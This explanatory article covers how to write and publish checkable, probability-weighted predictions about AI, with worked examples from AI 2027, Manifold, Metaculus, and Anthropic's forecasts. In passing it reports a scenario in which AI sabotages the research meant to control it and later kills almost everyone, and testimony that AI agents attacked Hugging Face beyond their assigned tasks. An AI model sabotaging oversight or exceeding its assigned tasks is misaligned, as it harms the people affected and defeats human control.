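# Publishing dated, probability-weighted predictions about AI: how to do it and what can go wrong

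## What a dated prediction with a stated probability is

A public prediction is a published, signed statement that a specific event will happen by a specific date, with a probability attached. Researchers, bloggers and forecasting websites now publish such predictions about AI, some to draw attention to what they think is coming. To be complete, a prediction also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened.

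"AI will soon transform film-making" has none of these parts. Because "soon" and "transform" have no agreed meaning, people could look at the same films at the end of 2026 and disagree about whether the claim had come true. Someone who had made it could point to three cinema releases from that year. *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* (Chen, 2026) reported the October release of the film Sanxingdui. *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (Baek, 2026) reported the November opening in South Korea of Raphael, a 138-minute science-fiction film. *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (CBS News, 2026) covered the December release of Gods Don't Give Gifts, in which every image came from generative AI. A sceptic could point to the work that two of these films took. The makers of Sanxingdui worked for more than two years, generated over 1.2 million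 preliminary images and went through more than a hundred versions of the whole film. Raphael needed 14 months of editing to keep its characters looking and moving the same way throughout.

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events. One of its questions, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate ...*, specifies an event (a complete film made from one request), a date, and a criterion that the film be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production. In the spring of 2026, the traders' bets put the chance at 26%. The criterion is loose, and traders argued about what would meet it. One asked whether a coding agent that scripts and edits a film would count, or only a video model. Another thought any combination of AI tools would count, provided a person could get a film out of about 20 seconds of prompting.

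The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) tightened the same question by adding a minimum running time of 90 minutes, but "comparable to a studio film" is still a matter of taste. Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success?* mostly avoids this problem by requiring $100 million in worldwide receipts within 12 months of release, a figure that anyone can look up. However, receipts measure whether audiences will pay to see a film, which is quite different from what a model can do.

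### What the number means

A probability for an event in 2027 measures how strongly the forecaster expects it. It can't be a count of how often the event occurs, as it could be for a coin toss, because 2027 comes only once. One ordinary way to make this measure concrete is through betting. A person who gives an event 80% should be as willing to bet $80 to win $20 that it will happen as to bet $20 to win $80 that it won't. Another is through the forecaster's record, since about 80% of all the events to which this person gives 80% should happen.

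On either reading, a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. If a laboratory demonstrates a convincing two-hour film from a single prompt before the deadline, that would not prove the traders at 26% wrong, since they thought it would happen about one time in four. One prediction is therefore weak evidence about the forecaster, whether or not the event happens.

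The probability of an event is distinct from the quality of the evidence for it, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports the two separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each. Likelihood is a probability, which can apply to a single event and can rest on expert judgment. Each likelihood term has a range, such as 66 to 100% for "likely" and 0 to 10% for "very unlikely". Confidence is a judgment in words, from "very low" to "very high", about the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and about how far experts agree. The note tells authors not to read confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) when they mean that they don't know.

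Confidence in the evidence behind a forecast is, among other things, a guide to how much the probability is likely to change. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, and another, who has read two news stories about an AI bill, gives a 50% chance that a parliament will pass it by June. Nothing anyone could ordinarily learn before the toss will change the coin forecast, but a phone call to a legislator's office might change the other to 15% or 90%.

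Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to state a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high. AI forecasters could hardly follow that rule, because they assign probabilities to events that have no precedent and on which experts disagree. Their readers therefore need some description of the evidence as well as the probability.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Judging calibration takes many predictions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70%, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time, and nine or more about 15% of the time.

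Good calibration is also not enough. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worked through a small example in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, in which rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help at all in deciding when to take an umbrella. The score that Brier proposed improves both with calibration and with the ability to tell one occasion from another. In the form most people now use, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

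Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A prediction of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can always get that score.

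Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they thought. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and publishes p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the term q(1 − q), but can reduce (p − q)² to zero by setting p equal to q. Someone who believes 80% and publishes 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and publishing 100% instead would raise it to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score by publishing the probability they believe.

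Published Brier scores are not always directly comparable, because they use different scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figures above. On that scale, the forecasts in his example scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for saying 30% every time. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) also uses this scale, on which a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

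Many AI predictions are about when something will happen rather than whether it will. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, and it can fall well before the median date. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median date is the end of 2030.

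You can estimate a median date from the probabilities given for several deadlines. In its June 2026 update, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a collection of odds from Manifold and a similar site, Metaculus, listed a 32% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) before 2028 and a 55% chance before 2030. The median therefore falls between those deadlines, probably in 2029. This estimate is rough because the entries come from separate questions. The same list gave AGI an 80% chance before 2039 but 78% before 2040, and a single forecaster could not consistently give the later deadline a lower probability.

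### From intelligence estimates to AI

Meteorologists were discussing percentages for rain by 1920. Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, made an influential case for doing the same with human affairs in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a classified essay from 1964. He recalled that in March 1951 the Board had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which surprised the chairman because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

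Kent and an ally, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched phrases to numbers, such as "almost certain" to about 93% and "probable" to about 75%. If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane, Kent wanted readers to understand that there was about one chance in four that he would. He kept the word "possible", on its own, for important events to which an analyst could not assign odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They largely won, and in a note to Kent's essay the CIA's editors concede that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

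Vague wording also protects the person who uses it. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can always claim that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had tried to prevent these excuses by collecting about 29,000 predictions, stated as probabilities, from 284 experts on politics and economics. His results, published in 2005, showed that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But he had to promise them anonymity, so their reputations weren't at stake.

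In a tournament that began in 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set five research teams the same forecasting questions and compared their Brier scores. Mellers and colleagues report on 199 questions from the first two years, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led their team, which won. The team had put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" beat every other group in the second year by a wide margin, which is hard to attribute to luck.

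It is less clear how well this applies to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Predictions about AI are often about events ten or twenty years away, and some of the most important have probabilities of a few percent or less.

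### The forms that AI predictions take

The simplest form is a personal list of predictions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini urged people to make one in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). Carlini complained that people will say AI can never reason but avoid any claim that a test could refute. To address this, Carlini offered a survey of about 30 questions, with an email every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind people of their answers.

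Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, published a fuller list for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For quantities, she gave a median and a range. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She gave about an 80% probability that AI would be able to do each of five tasks, including making a passable four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, so she expected to be right about four of them. She thought AI would probably still be unable to make a film of more than ten minutes that she could not easily tell from festival entries. Her probabilities were 10% for nearly full automation of AI research and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

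Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, states his confidence in words. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%. That score would make him very well calibrated if "high confidence" meant 95%, but very underconfident if it meant 75%.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. The best known, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. Detail helps readers picture events, but it makes the whole story less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, all ten come true only about 35% of the time. A scenario can therefore be worth reading even if its authors think it unlikely to happen as written.

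Expert panels put the same questions to many people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it launched with *Introducing LEAP*. In the spring of 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050, but that is a conditional prediction, a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. Here the condition is that the panel agrees before 2100. Counting the other 20% as "later or never" moves the 50% point to between 2050 and 2065.

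Forecasting platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus show a running probability that changes as users change their minds. Some users are now bots, including one account that bet against the prompted film, putting the chance at 12 to 15%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months.

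Statements by company leaders reach far more people than any of these, and they usually lack most of the parts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) cites three about 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. According to the article, none of this had happened. All three predictions had a date, but only Amodei's had an event that someone might measure. His 90% was the share of code that AI would write, and he gave no probability that AI would reach it.

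## Deciding whether to publish a prediction

A person can learn how well calibrated they are from dated predictions that they never publish. Publishing takes more work and risks embarrassment, so it needs a further reason. People usually publish to give others notice, to make themselves accountable, to find out exactly where they disagree with others, or to turn a vague worry into something people can act on. All four reasons played a part in the scenario AI 2027, which is a good case to test them on because it is so well known.

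### What AI 2027 is

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might surpass people within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025. In early 2027 they take over coding at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and then they take over the rest of its AI research. China steals the company's model. By the end of 2027 there is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging the research meant to control it, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches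 to a safer design and keeps control of its AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal in writing the AI 2027 scenario was predictive accuracy, and that it is not a recommendation. They thought claims about the future were often too vague, and wanted theirs to be concrete enough "to evaluate years later who was right". They also invited people to argue with it, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave further reasons in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that a concrete story gives critics a place to start, helps people who agree with it decide what to work on, and feels more pressing than an abstract argument. He also said the team wrote a second ending partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident in it than they were.

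AI 2027 is a scenario, not strictly a public prediction. It includes numerical forecasts, but most readers came for the story. Lifland credits much of its success to the blogger Scott Alexander, who spent far less time on it than his co-authors but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The response to AI 2027 is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a plain list of probabilities.

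### How many people it reached

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 web page and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Team members appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, on Glenn Beck's show and on Lawfare, and gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The attention lasted more than a year. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the group's next scenario and mentioned that Vice President JD Vance had read the first one.

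The effect of Vance's reading the scenario is harder to judge. In public, he treated a pause in AI development as conceivable but worried that it might leave the United States behind China. Some people who follow AI risk thought this was a great success for a single piece of writing, since he hadn't dismissed the idea. Others thought it showed that the scenario had failed to persuade him.

Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the response to AI 2027 was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which means he had seen roughly a one-in-ten chance of it getting this much attention. His team included a well-known blogger and a former OpenAI employee, and had spent more than a year on the work. Someone publishing alone can expect far less attention.

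### Testing the reasons

The most obvious reason to publish a prediction is to give people advance notice. A good example from outside AI is a question Metaculus posted in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone with staff or family in Kyiv who followed the forecast had almost two weeks' notice at 70%, and two months' notice at a probability that might already have justified a plan for leaving. One success proves little about the forecasters' skill, but this one shows that notice is useful only if people see the forecast in time and have a decision that depends on it.

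The advance notice Kokotajlo gave in 2021 had less obvious uses. In his blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports, among other things, more than a year before ChatGPT. (A later section covers the accuracy of his predictions.) The post clearly affected his own career. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and while he worked there he was not free to speculate in public as he liked. The sequel he had promised did not appear until he had left. Kokotajlo gives a less flattering account of himself in the announcement *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, saying he had meant to carry on to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

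Accountability is easier to demonstrate. After publishing AI 2027, the team asked sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that, as of April 2028, AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Kulveit stood to win $100 or lose $800, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above 8/9, or about 89%. Both bets have named judges. Most of the other offers depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028. A long scenario can contain dozens of claims but offer few independent tests, because many of the claims depend on the same event.

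Publishing the reasoning behind a prediction, and not just the date, also lets critics find mistakes before the deadline. Peter Johnson, a reader, noticed that part of the team's timelines model assumed such steeply accelerating progress that the starting point hardly mattered. He objected that under this assumption even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The team replied that the model was never meant for such cases and that a second model had influenced them more, but they admitted that they had built this part quickly and crudely. Lifland later said that Johnson's comments had led him to see problems in the model.

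The same openness helps people find out where they disagree. AI 2027's forecasts imply that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help in research, but only about a year with it. Steve Newman, a critic, argued that this requires nearly every part of the research process to speed up enormously, and that a single bottleneck would prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt answered that once AIs are better than the best researchers at everything, there are no tasks left that only humans can do. The bottleneck would then have to be a shortage of computing power for experiments. This exchange narrowed a general doubt about speed to the question of how much better researchers could do with the same computers, though it didn't settle the argument.

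Another reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay everything into the next decade. The team agreed that this was possible. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. The team gave this as one reason why its median date was later than its modal year. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project also publicised a piece in the magazine Asterisk on the common ground between its scenario and *AI as Normal Technology*, a rival account published in the same month as the scenario.

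Still, Lifland was disappointed by how few good responses it got from a million readers. It did little to change what Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain about in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that public debates about AI rarely end in precise forecasts that could turn out false.

AI 2027 least supports the remaining reason to publish, which is that a prediction gives people something to act on. The scenario gave the worry a date and a sequence of events, but by design it did not say what anyone should do. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted AI companies to take responsibility for the risks of their technology and objected to warnings that came without solutions. He was criticizing the companies, but the same complaint could be made about a forecaster who recommends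 no action.

### Whether dates change minds

Attention matters to most forecasters because they hope it will change what people think or do. The most direct test of this is an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and about policy.

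The nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, retraining money or limits on automation, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three timeline groups, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy views. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible.

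The experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four percentage points, so its null result doesn't mean that the effect is zero. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of five to six points. Menon and Zhang also varied only the year, and did not test whether the forecaster's identity or credibility matters. We can't infer much from ordinary survey respondents about legislators or AI researchers, who are often the people a forecaster most wants to reach.

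A larger experiment suggests that other kinds of message have a larger effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some of them read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one by 4.0. The pessimistic statement also raised the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

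These effects are larger than any Menon and Zhang found from changing a date, though the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. The effects also did not translate into action. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduced mobilisation overall. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did.

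The dates may have had little effect because they weren't news. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that Americans surveyed already expected AGI within five years and supported slowing AI down. By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the Swedish public considers transformative AI unlikely, and suggests that governments may therefore spend too little on long-term safety. Swedes would learn more from a prediction, if they believed it.

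Kokotajlo and colleagues never expected to move public opinion very far. In AI 2027, they forecast that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, even with AI by then capable of serious hacking. They pointed out that climate change had recently scored 1%.

### The case for not publishing

Readers may mistake a guess for a measurement when it is expressed as a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no similar cases to count. Defenders of such estimates reply that critics also make an estimate, though a vaguer one, when they call the risk "negligible".

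Each side is right about some predictions. If someone gives a model a 70% chance of passing a certain test by next December, readers can soon check the forecast and compare it with the forecaster's earlier ones. They can't check a 10% chance of extinction this century in time to use the answer, but that forecast becomes more useful when the forecaster names an earlier event that would change it. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe very unlikely and another gives it 10%, but both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national power grid. If the first gives such an attack a 1% chance in the next five years and the second gives it 80%, their forecasts of the attack are the ones worth publishing, because the next five years will probably resolve that disagreement.

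A date can also draw attention away from the argument around it. The New York Times ran the transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. Lifland describes a less dramatic change, in which Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The reasons for expecting trouble from automated AI research had hardly changed, but they made a less striking headline. Lifland says the name AI 2027 was partly to blame, and that readers focused on the year more than the team had anticipated. He still thinks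 the attention did some good, because many people came away believing that AGI could arrive soon.

Evidence about the present often makes a stronger case than a forecast. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) lists their concern as AI escaping human control. Common Dreams quoted Sanders's argument that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. That argument doesn't depend on a date, so it can't be disproved by a date passing.

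Kokotajlo himself now relies heavily on present evidence. His opening remarks to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), included a single dated probability, a guess of about 50% that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He spent much of his time on what AI systems already do. About a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although they knew that this was outside their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo complained that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several such incidents, with six days on site. He then asked for much more openness from AI companies and for a cut in the share of their computing power that they spend on AI research, from around half to perhaps 10%. His case did not depend on the forecast,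 which gave the senators an idea of how soon the problem might get worse.

Showing people what AI can do is another option, though the effects are hard to predict. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of the 1,041 working-age British adults in *Rage Against the Machine?* use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came to like the technology more, but also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Battiston and colleagues describe a study by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

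A forecaster who knows what should happen can also recommend it instead of making a prediction. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on a second scenario, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For people with less time, Lifland suggests criticising an existing forecast, for example by picking the number that seems most wrong and explaining why. Someone whose only contribution is a probability may do more good by adding it to a forecasting platform, which combines it with other people's estimates. The LEAP survey also combines estimates from its 339 experts every month.

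### Questions to ask before publishing

Some predictions are better kept in a private file, where the forecaster can still learn from them. These questions help identify the ones worth publishing.

- Would anyone do something different if the probability were much lower? If a legislator should require AI companies to report serious incidents whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 50%, it is better to argue for the requirement and leave the number out.
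- Does the number differ from those already public? If Metaculus shows 30% and you think 35%, a new article will tell readers almost nothing. If you think 80%, the reasons for the gap are worth their time.
- Can you explain in a paragraph where the number comes from, and what news would halve it? If you can't, critics will have nothing to work on, and readers will have to take the number on trust.
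- Has something already happened that would make the same point to the same people? If so, lead with that, and use the forecast to say how quickly things might change.
- Would the piece still be worth reading if the event came three years late? A good argument about what automated research would do to human oversight survives a delay. A warning that consists mainly of the year does not.
- Will you be free to revise it in public? An employer may let you publish once and then object to a correction, and readers will go on quoting a number that you no longer believe.

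## Writing a prediction that can be checked

A forecaster has to specify the event, the threshold it must reach, the date, the source that will be used to judge the outcome, how unclear cases will be handled, and any conditions. A prediction that leaves out any of these can seem clear when it is published but be impossible to score later.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, make the first four choices in a single sentence. They give a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will be able to succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to METR or other public evaluations. The words "or other" are a weakness because if METR measured seven hours and another group measured ten, nobody would know which figure counts. It would be safer to name one source, plus a second to use only if the first stops publishing.

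Ren and Khoja's predictions about mathematics show how to deal with unclear cases. They give a 40% chance that AI will outperform most human researchers in every area of mathematics by the end of 2028. They name a judge, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, and set strict rules that readers know in advance. The answer is no if people still have to supply the definitions or conjectures, or if there is even one niche field in which AI can't do research.

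Conditions cover events that would make the question pointless. Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance that a human will have a meaningful two-way conversation with a dolphin or whale before 2040, provided humans and dolphins or whales still exist. If a condition fails, the prediction is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, left several of these choices open when it predicted "powerful AI". In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. Its blog post about them said it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", but the document it submitted said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%.

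Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another version that month in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. If no such models exist in mid-2027, the blog post will look wrong, but Amodei's prediction will still have almost two years left.

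In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to turn the claim into something people could check. He started from Amodei's description of powerful AI. Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do remotely, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is hard to say what test would show that a model had met this description.

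Greenblatt replaced it with three things that such an AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

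He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year. If AI obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027, the prediction is clearly false. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and put his own at about 6%.

This is a great improvement, but the rule covers only a clear miss, so it's unclear how to score an AI that automates AI research but can't do most office jobs. Greenblatt says that automated AI research is the minimum the prediction implies, so he would probably count the prediction as wrong if AI couldn't do that. He doesn't name a judge, and he notes that a company's own staff could settle the question more easily than outsiders, who might not see a model that the company keeps for internal use.

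Greenblatt also wanted evidence before July 2027, because if Anthropic was right, people would need to know early enough to prepare. The company had published almost no predictions for the period before then, so he worked out what its view implied. He compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Date | What should be true inside the leading AI company |
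| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
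| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

He himself predicted that December 2026 would look roughly like the row for March 2026. He also said in advance that if the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%.

As of December 2026 the prediction is still open, but progress appears to be well behind this timeline. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that Claude led 26% of the model research that Anthropic measured in August, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work, and the report says nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. Greenblatt's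 compressed timeline needed about 1.7 times the AI 2027 pace.

The rows about engineers' speed are harder to check. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model sped up the company's overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. That doesn't contradict the June row, because engineers can work much faster without overall progress speeding up nearly as much. One of METR's own calculations, based on how much code Anthropic produces, gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. But METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier than human code or include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write before. Greenblatt had expected this part to be hard to judge.

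Progress has also beaten some of Greenblatt's own expectations. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Greenblatt used a trend that implied a horizon of about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that models reached that in April. Greenblatt expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that by July 2026. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, though full validation could take several years. Proving unsolved theorems was one of the abilities in Amodei's description, so without Greenblatt's three tests, someone could point to that result in mid-2027 and say that the prediction had come true. A clear miss looks like the most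 probable result under those tests, though it would be only modest evidence against a forecaster who had given the prediction a 50% chance.

### Whose code is "the code"?

Amodei made only one nearer prediction, in the same conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. Asked about jobs, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

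The first part has a threshold and a deadline, 10 September 2025 at the latest, but it doesn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to cover "all the code produced", which is a natural reading.

On that reading, the prediction failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. Surveys also suggest that the prediction failed, although no one has measured the whole industry. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar in which respondents put the share at 42% in 2025, including code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Even a year after the deadline,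 *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reported a figure of only 47%, from a survey by JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt applied a more charitable reading that counts only Anthropic's code. Even then, the answer depends on which code one includes. He estimated that in October 2025 AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged (added to code that colleagues use or that the company might deploy). A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If one also counted single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

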